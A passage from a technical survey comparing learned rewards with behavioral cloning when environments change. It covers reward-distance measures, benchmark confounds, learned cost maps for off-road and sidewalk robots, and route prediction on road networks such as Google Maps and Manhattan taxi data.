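under R_A. K is large if the chosen transitions seldom include ones that these policies make in the target. The guarantee is valid but weak. In the three-state world with the goal and the pit, with equal weight on every conceivable transition, K can be 18. Even a distance of 0.01 then gives a bound above 16, although the worst policy loses only 9.

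### Whose dynamics the distance uses

Computing EPIC requires rewards for transitions that never happen, such as a robot jumping across a room, and a learned reward may be arbitrary there. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a simulated robot arm. EPIC put a reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165) than one fitted to reward labels (0.182). But policies trained on the first returned 32.8 and policies trained on the second returned 82.3, so EPIC ranked the rewards in the wrong order. The paper's own measure, the dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD), adjusts the rewards using next states from a model of the environment, and it ranked these two correctly.

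But these policies ran in the same environment as before, and DARD assumes that the dynamics stay similar. In the left-and-right world, the dynamics change. DARD with the source dynamics gives a distance of exactly 0 between the true reward and the source advantages, because both adjusted rewards favor left over right at A and are 0 elsewhere. With the swapped dynamics, the distance is 1, the largest possible. EPIC, with equal weight on all transitions, gives 0.59. A reward entangled with the source dynamics can therefore get a perfect score from a measure that uses those dynamics.

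The distances in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) bound the worst-case loss from above and below, but only for one given set of dynamics. They would also give the source advantages a distance of 0 in the source. A small distance is good evidence of transfer only if it is calculated with the target's dynamics, or with transitions broad enough to include what a new policy will do there. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that even DARD uses some transitions that may be impossible.

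Testing a recovered reward by training a policy on it can also miss errors in the reward. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the recovered reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A and passes the test. If A becomes unreachable, the agent chooses C, the user's last choice. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a reward distance as well as the returns of trained policies.

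### Five confounds

Only re-optimization has access to the target environment, so some of its lead over copying methods may come from that access rather than from knowing what the demonstrator wanted. A comparison could remove this difference by giving a copying method the same access. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies one such method in theory. The learner has demonstrations from the source environment and trajectories without expert actions from the target, and it can abstain instead of acting.

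Another solution is to train a new policy in the target environment, using the clone's log-probabilities as the reward. This reward is essentially Lazzati and Metelli's centroid for a maximum-entropy expert.

In MAGICAL, GAIL did better than behavioral cloning on new layouts but worse on new colors, so neither method can substitute for the other.

A clone that fits its training environment poorly can appear unable to transfer. In *f-IRL*'s tests, clones were already far below the expert on the healthy ant. Labyrinth, a 2025 benchmark, is a clearer example. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) trained a clone on one set of small mazes and tested it on others with different walls. It solved 37 percent of the training mazes and 2 percent of the test mazes. With ten times as much training, it solved 100 and 34 percent. With a stronger image network,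 it solved 100 and 53 percent, so poor fitting explained most of the original failure on the test mazes.

Many transfer tests suit state-only methods because the goal is at a fixed place, which a state-only reward can express. DERAIL includes a task where the reward depends on the action, and the correct action depends on which half of a list has the larger sum. State-only AIRL did poorly on this task, while behavioral cloning matched the expert.

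A weak training algorithm can lower any score, including the oracle's. In the changed maze above, policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons did better than the oracle policies trained on the true reward (−5.04 against −6.59), so the oracle was evidently not optimal. AIRL is also difficult to run. *imitation* (2022) reports that its library's version of AIRL fell short of the expert on the ant and the Walker even when the environment did not change.

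### A design that separates them

A fair test would run seven arms with the same demonstrations and observations. The five arms that train in the target environment would also use the same training algorithm and budget.

| Arm | Practice in the target | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New policy on the true reward (oracle) | Yes | Upper reference |
| Behavioral clone, unchanged | No | Damage to a plain copy |
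| GAIL policy, unchanged | No | Benefit of practice in the source |
| New policy on the clone's log-probabilities | Yes | Benefit of practice in the target |
| New policy on a constant reward | Yes | Clues from episode endings |
| New policy on a recovered state-only reward | Yes | Benefit of the recovered reward |
| New policy on a recovered reward that includes actions | Yes | Effect of the state-only restriction |

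Suppose the oracle scores 100, the clone 20, the policy trained on the clone's log-probabilities 45, and the policy trained on the recovered state-only reward 60. In the usual comparison, the recovered reward would appear to add 40 points over the clone. At least 25 of those points came from practice, so the reward added at most 15.

Before the environment changes, the experimenters should check that the clone matches the expert and that each recovered reward can train a new policy in the source environment. They should repeat the test with two true rewards, one that depends only on states and one that also penalizes effort. In small environments, exact planning can replace training. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* also asks researchers to state which differences in reward their data can identify. This matters here because no training algorithm can recover a difference that the data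 cannot identify.

The size of the change should also vary, since every method ties when the change is mild. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a convenient scheme, although it doesn't study imitation. It multiplies a simulated robot's mass or the ground friction by 1.5^λ, with λ between −2 and 2, so the heaviest robot weighs about five times as much as the lightest. It uses the 20 settings nearest to normal to test within the familiar range, and 10 from the two extremes to test beyond it. Running the seven arms at each setting would show how large a change has to be before copying fails.

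A test should also include both changes the agent can see and changes it can't, and report the results separately. Labyrinth's images show the walls, so a good enough clone could choose correctly in a maze it had never visited. Nothing in the left-and-right world indicates that the actions have been swapped, so no amount of training in the source environment would help a clone there.

### How close recent benchmarks come

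Labyrinth has several of the necessary parts. It keeps the training, validation and test mazes separate, and its program can compute the best action in every position, which would provide an exact oracle. It also addresses a weakness of older benchmarks. Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded one successful sequence of actions in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Replaying that sequence blindly in 100 new episodes passed the usual threshold for solving the task. However, the methods they tested in Labyrinth could practice only in the training mazes, and none re-optimized a reward in the test mazes.

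The experiment by Villin and colleagues comes closest to the full design, with copied policies and near-exact planning. It mainly lacks an arm in which a planner uses the clone's log-probabilities as its reward. Adding that arm would take little computation in such small worlds, and would show whether knowing the target dynamics helps when the reward contains no information beyond the demonstrator's choices.

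## Learned cost maps on unseen terrain

Off-road robots usually have a perception system, which turns camera images and laser scans into a description of each patch of ground, and a planner, which finds a path across the ground. The planner already contains a model of how the vehicle moves, and that model remains valid on new terrain. The planner also needs a cost for each patch, which measures how bad the patch is to drive over. These costs determine, for example, how many meters of road the robot will drive to avoid one meter of bushes. A cost map is a grid of these costs, and a cost is a negative reward.

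For a long time engineers set the costs by hand, but a robot can instead learn them from paths an expert has driven or drawn. When the robot goes somewhere new, only the terrain changes, and re-optimization is ordinary planning on a new map. The robot doesn't have to train a new policy from scratch, so most of the retraining problems in the ant and robot-arm experiments don't arise. The learned costs can still fail if the features the robot perceives mean something different in the new place.

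### Plan, raise, lower, repeat

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, describe each cell x of a map by a list of features F(x), such as color, height and vegetation. The cost of a cell is a weighted sum w·F(x), and the cost of a path is the total over its cells. They look for weights that make the expert's path cheaper than every other path between the same two points, with room to spare:

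cost(expert's path) ≤ cost(other path) − loss(other path).

In its simplest form, the loss counts the cells on the other path that the expert did not visit. A slightly different path therefore has to be only slightly more expensive, and a very different one much more expensive. There are too many paths to check one by one, but it is enough to check the path with the smallest right-hand side. An ordinary planner can find it if the algorithm subtracts the loss from the cost map first. Training repeats three steps:

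1. Compute the cost map from the current weights and subtract the loss.
2. Plan the cheapest path from the expert's start to the expert's goal.
3. Raise the weights of features that the planned path crosses more than the expert's path does, and lower the weights of features that it crosses less.

The rule closely resembles the one in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, but it compares the expert's feature counts with those of a single best path instead of an average over all paths. (It also keeps the weights small, which the example below leaves out.)

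### A patch of grass

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal on the far side of a patch of grass. It can cross 3 cells of grass or follow 5 cells of road around the left side, and the expert takes the road. Both kinds of ground start with a cost of 1 per cell. Training subtracts a loss of 0.5 for each grass cell, which lowers the grass route's total cost by 1.5. Each round changes the cost per cell of each kind of ground by 0.05 times the difference between the two routes' counts of that cell, so grass goes up by 0.15 and road goes down by 0.25.

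| Rounds completed | Grass, per cell | Road, per cell | Grass route, after discount | Road route | Planned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.00 | grass |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.75 | 1.95 | 3.75 | grass |
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 2.40 | 2.50 | grass |
| 3 | 1.45 | 0.25 | 2.85 | 1.25 | road |

Without the discount, training would have stopped after two rounds, when the grass route had a cost of 3.90 and the road route had a cost of 2.50. The discount makes the algorithm continue until the road route's cost is lower by a clear margin.

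On a new map where the road goes around the right side of the grass, a planner with these costs still takes the road. A clone that had learned "turn left when there is grass ahead" would go the wrong way.

The learned costs are less reliable when the detour is longer. The expert's choice shows only that 5 cells of road are better than 3 of grass, so grass must cost at least 1.67 times as much as road. The learned ratio is 5.8, mostly because of the step size and the discount. If a new map offers 2 cells of grass or 10 of road, the road has the lower learned cost, 2.50 compared with 2.90, but the demonstration doesn't show that the expert would choose it. A second demonstration in which the expert crosses the grass on such a map would bring the ratio below 5.

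### Held-out regions and a next-action classifier

Ratliff and colleagues trained the method on satellite images, with a single example path each time. One path followed a road and the other stayed under trees. In a different region of the map, the planner followed roads after the first example and stayed under trees after the second. In another experiment, the features came from a laser scan taken by helicopter. The planned paths in a held-out region often matched the expert's, and those that differed still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

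Ratliff and colleagues also tried behavioral cloning. They trained a classifier on the same examples to predict which neighboring cell the expert would enter next, using the same local features plus the distance and direction to the goal. It was right 70 to 85 percent of the time, but its paths were poor. If errors are independent, a classifier with 85 percent accuracy has about a 4 percent chance of getting every step of a 20-step path right. They describe the classifier's loss on held-out terrain as "much larger" than that of maximum margin planning, but don't give a figure.

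The comparison is not quite a test of transfer, because the classifier's paths were a poor match even for the training examples. The classifier's input also covered only the ground around the robot, whereas the planner used the whole map. A clone given the whole map might have done better, although it would have had to learn route planning from a handful of examples.

The same paper has a theorem about new maps. Suppose the robot receives n maps in turn, plans a path on each, and afterwards sees the expert's path and updates its weights. If a single set of weights w* satisfies the margin on every map, and the features are bounded, the total loss is at most

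‖w*‖ √(n(1 + ln n)),

where ‖w*‖ is the length of w*. The average loss per map is then at most 0.24‖w*‖ over 100 maps and 0.03‖w*‖ over 10,000. The maps can differ from each other in any way, so long as one set of weights suits them all. This is a formal version of the requirement that features mean the same thing everywhere.

### LEARCH

A weighted sum of features is often too simple. It can also produce zero or negative costs, while many planners need every cost to be positive. In the grass example, one more round would have brought the cost of road to zero. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) extended maximum margin planning beyond weighted sums. *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell) then introduced LEARCH, a simpler algorithm that converges faster.

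LEARCH plans a path as before, then labels the cells on that path +1 and those on the expert's path −1. It fits a function that predicts the labels from the cells' features. The function can be a neural network, a decision tree or a weighted sum. LEARCH adds a small multiple of the function's output to the logarithm of the cost, which multiplies each cost by a positive factor, so costs can never reach zero.

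With a step of 0.2, each round in the grass example multiplies the cost of grass by 1.22 and the cost of road by 0.82. The planner again switches to the demonstrated road after three rounds, when the costs are 1.82 and 0.55. But the ratio is now 3.3 instead of 5.8, so on the map with 2 cells of grass or 10 of road, the LEARCH costs favor the grass, whereas the other algorithm's costs favor the road.

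Updating costs by multiplication makes large differences in cost easier to learn. Ratliff and colleagues compared the algorithms on a held-out region using very simple features, blurred versions of a grayscale satellite image. Maximum margin planning learned costs so similar that the planner took roughly the shortest route. LEARCH with a weighted sum in the exponent reproduced the expert's behavior after six rounds.

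On satellite data for a larger vehicle, more flexible functions such as neural networks and trees often fitted the training paths more closely but did worse on validation paths. A weighted sum plus a few small decision trees gave the best results.

Human demonstrations also drove some learned costs too low. If an expert stays farther from an obstacle than any planner would, the lowest-cost path is always slightly shorter than the expert's. The algorithm then repeatedly lowers the cost of the ground there, until the cost of grass is almost zero. Ratliff and colleagues fixed this by giving the two paths equal total weight in each update, regardless of their length.

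### Crusher

The largest field trials of these methods used Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle that can climb steep slopes and cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) reports two sets of trials. In one, Crusher planned long routes using cost maps that LEARCH produced from satellite and aerial data. In the other, LEARCH determined how Crusher computed costs from its own cameras and lasers while driving.

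Crusher drove more than 600 km with the learned overhead maps in officially monitored tests. *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) had reported 300 km. The courses were up to 20 km long, at sites across the United States. In two comparisons, the team ran the same course with a learned map and with a hand-tuned one. They scored each run by the costs that Crusher's onboard system assigned to the ground it crossed.

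| Course | Overhead map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1 | Hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2 | Learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2 | Hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2 | None | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly farther than with hand-tuned maps but incurred 23 percent less cost on one course and 15 percent less on the other. It made only one run with each map on each course, but the difference in average cost was statistically significant when the team treated each stretch between waypoints as a separate trial. The learned maps also took less work, since on a site of 2 square kilometers an expert needed 12 minutes to draw example paths, compared with an hour to label the terrain and tune the costs by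 hand.

However, the expert drew new example paths on images of each site. The results over the 600 km therefore show that costs can generalize from a few drawn paths to the rest of a site, but not that costs learned at one site work at another.

The onboard trials come closer to testing transfer. Safety operators drove Crusher by remote control for about 3 km over several months, in different places and weather. The hand-tuned costs had taken more than three years to develop, with 145 changes to the function's structure and over 300 to its parameters. The team then compared the hand-tuned costs with three learned versions, over 295 stretches each and more than 150 km in all. Silver and colleagues do not say how much of this ground was new.

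The best learned cost map was about as safe as the hand-tuned one and slightly faster, at 3.39 m/s compared with 3.24 m/s. Another learned map doubled the rate of emergency stops from 0.027 to 0.054 per stretch, or from about 8 stops to about 16.

The version that failed had learned its costs with Crusher's long-range planner, which ignores the vehicle's turning limits. The short-range planner respects those limits and considers only a few possible maneuvers. Suppose the long-range planner can get around a rock at an extra cost of 2. Once the rock costs 3, that planner avoids it, as the expert did, and training stops raising the cost. If the tightest swerve available to the short-range planner adds 5, it will steer Crusher into the rock, which adds only 3. Silver and colleagues likewise found that the learned costs were too low for Crusher to avoid obstacles.

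This problem is similar to, but milder than, the entangled rewards in the maze and ant experiments. Cost maps usually avoid it because the vehicle and planner stay the same, but here they didn't.

The Crusher trials did not include a policy trained by behavioral cloning, so they did not test Silver and colleagues' argument against that method. They argue, reasonably, that predicting actions works for simple tasks such as following a marked path, but not for long routes, because the prediction does not account for where an action leads. The learned costs were also state-only, meaning they covered the terrain but not the vehicle's movements. Silver and colleagues suggested learning preferences about movements, such as a preference for gentle curves, as future work.

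### From hand-made features to deep networks

Crusher's perception software computed features that engineers had designed. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) combined Ziebart and colleagues' method with a deep network. Each update compares the expert's visits to each grid cell with the visits the model predicts, instead of comparing feature counts. If the expert crosses a cell once and the model predicts 0.3 visits, the difference is 0.7, and training adjusts the network to raise the reward there. Because the network computes rewards from features, the rewards of similar cells change too.

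Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner applied deep cost maps to urban path planning in *Watch This* (2016). Their network processes each cell's surroundings at several scales and treats a given pattern the same way anywhere on the map. A 2025 navigation system for sidewalks and parks reuses this design.

### Sidewalks in new neighborhoods

Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025), in *CRESTE*, study mapless navigation, in which a robot has to reach a distant goal without a detailed map. (They are not the team that tested AIRL on the disabled ant.) A public routing service supplies rough waypoints 10 meters apart, and the robot has to find its own way between them while keeping to sidewalks and crosswalks. Their system, CRESTE, has three parts:

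- A perception network turns a camera image and laser distances into a top-down grid of features.
- A reward network gives each cell of the grid a score.
- A planner compares 31 curved paths and picks the best, balancing the learned cost against progress toward the next waypoint.

The team had only 3 hours of demonstrations, very little for learning what a sidewalk looks like in every kind of light. They therefore trained the perception network to reproduce the outputs of two large vision models, DINOv2 and Segment Anything 2, which had learned from far more images. They wanted a sidewalk to produce similar features on a new street or in different weather.

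They also collected a second kind of human judgment. Where the robot's plans differed from the expert's, the software drew 10 alternative paths and an operator marked the unacceptable ones, which the paper calls counterfactuals. The reward network then learns to maximize

J(expert) − [αJ(marked paths) + (1 − α)J(current policy)],

where J is the total reward and α is 0.5. A demonstration shows where the expert went but not which of the alternatives would have been just as good. The marked paths supply some of that information.

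The behavioral cloning baseline was ViNT, a large navigation model. Zhang and colleagues kept most of it frozen and trained only the part that processes the goal, on the same 3 hours of data. The robot made two runs of about 100 meters with each method at each of five places, and a person intervened whenever it strayed from normal behavior, for instance by leaving the sidewalk. At the three places not in the training data, ViNT needed 7.19, 18.36 and 10.96 interventions per 100 meters, and CRESTE needed 0.86, 3.73 and 0.00.

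The table gives simple averages of the published rates over the two familiar places and the three new ones. PACER+G combines obstacle avoidance with a learned map of terrain costs, and the user ranks the types of ground for that map. "Structured features" are the final stage of the perception network, which fills in hidden areas and separates objects.

| Method | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
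| CRESTE | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| CRESTE without structured features | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| CRESTE without marked paths | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| CRESTE without either | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| ViNT (behavioral cloning) | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| PACER+G | 9.1 | 11.7 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 10.4 | 11.0 |

Obstacle avoidance, which learns nothing from demonstrations, did about equally well in the familiar and new places, so the new places were probably not much harder. ViNT did a little better than obstacle avoidance in the familiar places and a little worse in the new ones, mostly because of one shopping area. CRESTE did no worse in the new places than in the familiar ones.

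But most of the gap between CRESTE and ViNT, the behavioral clone, already existed in the familiar places, where ViNT needed four times as many interventions as CRESTE. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too small for cloning and contained mostly straight paths, so ViNT had few chances to learn why the expert turned.

The most informative comparison is between ViNT, the behavioral clone, and the version of CRESTE with neither structured features nor marked paths. This version still used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward for planning, but it needed 10.5 interventions in the new places, against 12.2 for ViNT, and did worse than ViNT in the familiar places. With so few runs, neither difference means much. Learning a reward and planning with it was therefore not enough to produce CRESTE's lead. Most of that lead came from better features and extra human judgments,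 neither of which ViNT had. A clone that used CRESTE's perception network would be a fairer comparison.

CRESTE also drove a 1.9 km route in an unseen neighborhood with one intervention. PACER+G needed 48 interventions and ran out of time after 1.3 km. ViNT was not tested on this route.

### Unfamiliar ground

Some failures came from surfaces that were rare in the training data. PACER+G had trouble assigning a cost to the bumpy mats that mark the edge of a crossing for blind pedestrians. On the long route, it also produced poor cost maps when light and weather differed from those in the training data. CRESTE did better on both, but its performance depended partly on its laser. At a museum that was also new to it, it needed 0.76 interventions per 100 meters with the laser and 1.38 with a single camera. The rate was higher with the camera because glare in the lens spoiled the cost maps.

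CRESTE also fails in ways unrelated to cost. It plans from a single moment's observations, so it keeps no record of a dead end it has just left and has trouble navigating among pedestrians. An engineer also has to set the balance between following the cost map and making progress toward the goal. Zhang and colleagues expect this tuning to cause problems where waypoints are unreliable.

The shopping area was the hardest unseen location for both CRESTE and ViNT. The sidewalk and road there looked alike, and PACER+G assigned them the wrong costs. If two surfaces produce the same features, any cost function based on those features gives them the same cost, so more demonstrations with the same sensors would not help.

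## Route choice on road networks

Planning a route on roads is similar to planning across open ground because only the costs are unknown. But drivers have a different destination on every trip, which gives learned rewards an advantage over copied policies that is easy to measure.

### Three thousand numbers or three million

In the introduction to *EvIL*, Sapora and colleagues compare how many numbers a reward and copied policies need to cover every destination on a road network. Suppose the network has |S| junctions with |A| exits each. A policy copied from a driver heading to one destination is a table of the driver's preference for each exit, which takes |S||A| numbers. Each destination needs its own table, so covering them all takes |S|²|A| numbers. A reward takes |S||A| numbers, one per exit, because a planner can use the same reward to find a route to any destination. With 1,000 junctions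 and 3 exits each, the reward takes 3,000 numbers and the copied policies take 3,000,000.

The arithmetic is correct for the two lookup tables it compares, but modern behavioral clones use neural networks, which can take the destination as an input. A rule such as "take the exit that points most directly toward the destination" covers every destination with almost no parameters.

The count also leaves out the map. The planner uses the road graph to turn 3,000 costs into 3,000,000 choices. A clone without the graph has to learn both where the roads go and what drivers prefer from the demonstrations. Giving the clone some of the same information, such as the remaining road distance to the destination, would make the comparison fairer. The planner's remaining advantage would then depend on how many trips the clone needs to learn from.

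### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their maximum-entropy method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, who drove more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network around Pittsburgh had over 300,000 segments. The team learned 22 weights for road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn, rather than a separate value for each segment. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403.

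Given a trip's start and end, the method predicted a route that shared, on average, 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's. The fastest route shared 72.4 percent, and maximum margin planning, which also learns costs, reached 75.3 percent. None of the methods in this comparison copied the drivers' turns directly.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) added that comparison using the same drivers. Its copying method predicts the turn that drivers most often took at the same intersection when heading for the same part of the map. This is behavioral cloning with a lookup table, so the parameter count applies to it directly.

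The table became less accurate as it distinguished more destinations. It predicted 85.8 percent of turns correctly when it treated the whole map as one destination, and 73.1 percent with a grid of 100 by 100 destinations. With a grid of 2,000 by 2,000, accuracy fell to 59.3 percent because most entries had few or no past trips behind them. Random guessing was correct 46.4 percent of the time. The learned costs predicted 91.0 percent of turns correctly, or 93.2 percent with the time of day, day of the week and traffic reports included.

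The differences were larger for whole routes.

| Method | Distance shared with the driver's route | Routes sharing at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Table of past turns, best version | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| Fastest route | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| Learned costs | 82.6% | 61.0% |

Learned costs scored 20 points higher than the table on shared distance. The fastest route, which uses no information about the drivers' behavior, scored 10 points higher than the table. About half of the lead therefore came from having a map and a planner, and the rest from learning the drivers' preferences. The table was also a weak example of behavioral cloning, because it could not apply what it learned at one intersection to similar ones.

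### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues' *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) is the largest published study of inverse reinforcement learning on real data, with a road graph of about 200 million states. At that size, even a single update is difficult to compute, because the maximum-entropy method works outward from the destination one road segment at a time and accounts for every possible path. Each destination needs its own calculation, which has to be redone whenever the reward changes.

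A shortest-path search such as Dijkstra's algorithm needs far less computation than the maximum-entropy method, but it considers only the best path. Suppose a junction has two routes onward, with costs of 10 and 11. The search gives the junction a value of −10. The maximum-entropy value is log(e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹¹) ≈ −9.69, because it includes both routes. The maximum-entropy method is therefore better suited to modeling drivers who don't always take the best route.

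Barnes and colleagues combine the two in receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP). It uses the expensive calculation for the next H turns and the cheap one for the rest of the trip:

1. Find the best path to the destination from every road segment with Dijkstra's algorithm.
2. Starting from those values, run H rounds of the maximum-entropy calculation to get a probability for each turn.
3. From each point on a recorded route, simulate trips that follow these probabilities for H turns and then take the best path.
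4. Simulate the same trips again, but make the first turn the one the real driver took.
5. Raise the reward of roads that appear more often in the second set of trips, and lower the reward of roads that appear more often in the first.

With a horizon of H = 0, the method reduces to maximum margin planning, and with no limit on H it becomes the maximum-entropy method. A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 percent faster than the maximum-entropy method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also plan this way, weighing nearby options and approximating the rest.

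They also divided the world into regions, each with its own reward, and merged road segments that had only one exit into the next segment. The data came from people using Google's navigation over two weeks, with different dates for training and evaluation. The training set had 110 million trips and the validation set had 10 million. Training the final worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years.

The strictest measure is the share of trips for which the predicted route exactly matches the driver's. For car trips, this share was 42.8 percent with travel times and hand-tuned penalties and 49.6 percent with the worldwide model, a relative gain of about 16 percent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested in nine metropolitan areas, it rose from 44.8 to 55.6 percent. The table shows results for car trips in those nine areas, and its last four rows use RHIP as the learning method.

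| Costs | Learned parameters (worldwide) | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | – | 40.3% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network on road features | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| One number for each link in the graph | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus one number for each link | 360 million | 50.3% |

Without the separate number for each link, more than half of the gain over the hand-tuned costs disappears. Some of these numbers correct errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large bonus for that road, which offset the penalty for private roads. In Spokane, it learned a large penalty for a stretch that the map listed as drivable but was blocked by flexible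 posts. If the city removed the posts, the learned penalty would still steer routes away from that stretch.

The learning method mattered much less. With the same reward model, the maximum-entropy method matched 50.1 percent of routes, so RHIP's main benefit is speed.

Barnes and colleagues did not test behavioral cloning, citing the parameter count and the number of predictions a cloned policy would have to make. The average car trip in their data covers about 100 road segments, so the policy would have to make about 100 predictions in sequence for every request. With a learned reward, Google can compute each segment's reward in advance, store it, and answer requests with a fast graph search. This is a good reason to deploy a reward, but it doesn't show that a clone's routes would match drivers' choices less well. The experiment compared learned rewards with hand-tuned ones, and the learned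 ones did better.

The drivers were also using Google's navigation on these trips, and many presumably followed its suggestions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that the routes a platform selects may not reveal what the population prefers.

### A new destination

Zhao and Liang (2022), in *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Route Choice Modeling*, tested a clone that could share parameters across destinations. They used taxi trips in a part of Shanghai with 320 intersections and 714 road links. The clone was a neural network whose inputs included the shortest distance from the current link to the destination and the number of turns on the shortest path, so it had some of the map information available to the planner. They compared it with versions of GAIL and AIRL that had the same inputs.

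None of the test destinations appeared in the training trips. The table shows edit distance (lower is better), which is the number of links to add, remove or replace to turn the predicted route into a real one, divided by the length of the real route.

| Method | 100 training trips | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 0.557 | 0.399 | 0.207 |
| GAIL | 0.303 | 0.250 | 0.225 |
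| AIRL | 0.248 | 0.205 | 0.194 |
| Path size logit | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0.264 |

(Path size logit is a standard model in transport research that chooses among a few candidate routes, here the five shortest.)

The clone was by far the worst of the four with 100 trips, but with 10,000 it beat GAIL and came close to AIRL. Sharing parameters therefore removed most of the disadvantage expected from the count, but only with plenty of data.

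The explicit reward also explains little of AIRL's lead over the clone when there are few training trips. With 100 trips, GAIL closed about four fifths of the gap between the clone and AIRL, even though it yields no reusable reward. Unlike the clone, GAIL and AIRL were both trained by trying out routes on the network. AIRL's predicted routes came from the policy it trained alongside the reward, so the experiment compares three imitation policies and doesn't test re-optimizing a policy from the learned reward.

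AIRL's reward was not the one with fewer parameters, either. Zhao and Liang found that standard AIRL, which didn't take the destination as an input, often produced routes that looped and never reached the destination. They solved this by adding the destination as an input to both the policy and the reward. A planner would not have needed this change to the reward, because it can treat arrival at the destination as the end of the trip.

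With enough data, a policy can do very well without any reward. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to predict the next turn on routes through Manhattan from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. One model learned from 2.9 million computed shortest paths between real taxi pickup and dropoff points. On pairs of origin and destination that were not in its training data, 97 percent of its routes were the shortest path.

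The transformer was not a compact policy, however. It had 89 million parameters, while a table with a number for every street and destination would have about 45 million entries, since Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets in this data. A planner would need only the map and 9,846 street lengths.

*A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) describes RoutesFormer, a sequence model that predicts routes without a reward, and Zhao and Liang's AIRL as strong baselines. It is no longer safe to assume that the reward-based method will predict trips in a familiar network more accurately.

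### A closed road

The case for learning a reward is stronger when a road closes. If a bridge is shut, a driver 5 kilometers away has to decide whether to head toward it. A planner using the learned reward removes the bridge from its road graph and avoids it from the start. A cloned policy makes the same turn as before, because nothing at that junction has changed. Blocking illegal turns helps only once the policy reaches the bridge, when it may have to go all the way back.

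*Navigate Like a Cabbie* applies this argument to congestion. The correct turn depends on conditions on every road ahead, so a model that predicts turns directly has to learn how each of those conditions affects each choice. In a model that learns a reward, only the reward for using the congested road changes. A clone like Zhao and Liang's could also adapt if someone recalculated its distances to the destination after the closure, though they did not try this.

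Ziebart and colleagues included reports of closed roads and lanes among their features, but they tested these together with accidents, congestion and the time of day. The gain from 91.0 to 93.2 percent of turns predicted correctly therefore does not show how well the model handles a closure.

The closest test of copied policies is an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who forced their transformers off course. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one, always keeping the destination reachable. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid, meaning the model never chose a nonexistent street and stopped at the destination.

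| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path model's training routes averaged about 40 turns. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes that long would include at least one. Since 31 percent of the routes failed, a single detour was probably enough to make most of the affected routes fail.

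The streets did not change in this experiment, so the failures come from covariate shift. A model trained only on shortest paths has no examples of a driver recovering from a mistake. The model trained on random walks had many, and it was much more robust. But it was also about 17 times larger and trained on about 40 times as much data, and the demonstrator it copied chose poor routes.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even this model had an incoherent map of the city. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. From that activity, they could read the exact set of legal turns at 99.4 percent of intersections, and they found a "goal compass" representing the direction of the destination. The model fails because it stops representing its own position reliably, mostly on long trips when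 the destination is still far away. Repeated detours produce many such trips. The model made far fewer illegal turns when the team strengthened its internal signal for its true position.

The parameter count does not show, for example, that the compass uses one mechanism for every destination. Better training can also make a copied policy more robust. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained transformers on Manhattan taxi rides to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. These transformers performed better on random detours than transformers trained with the standard objective.

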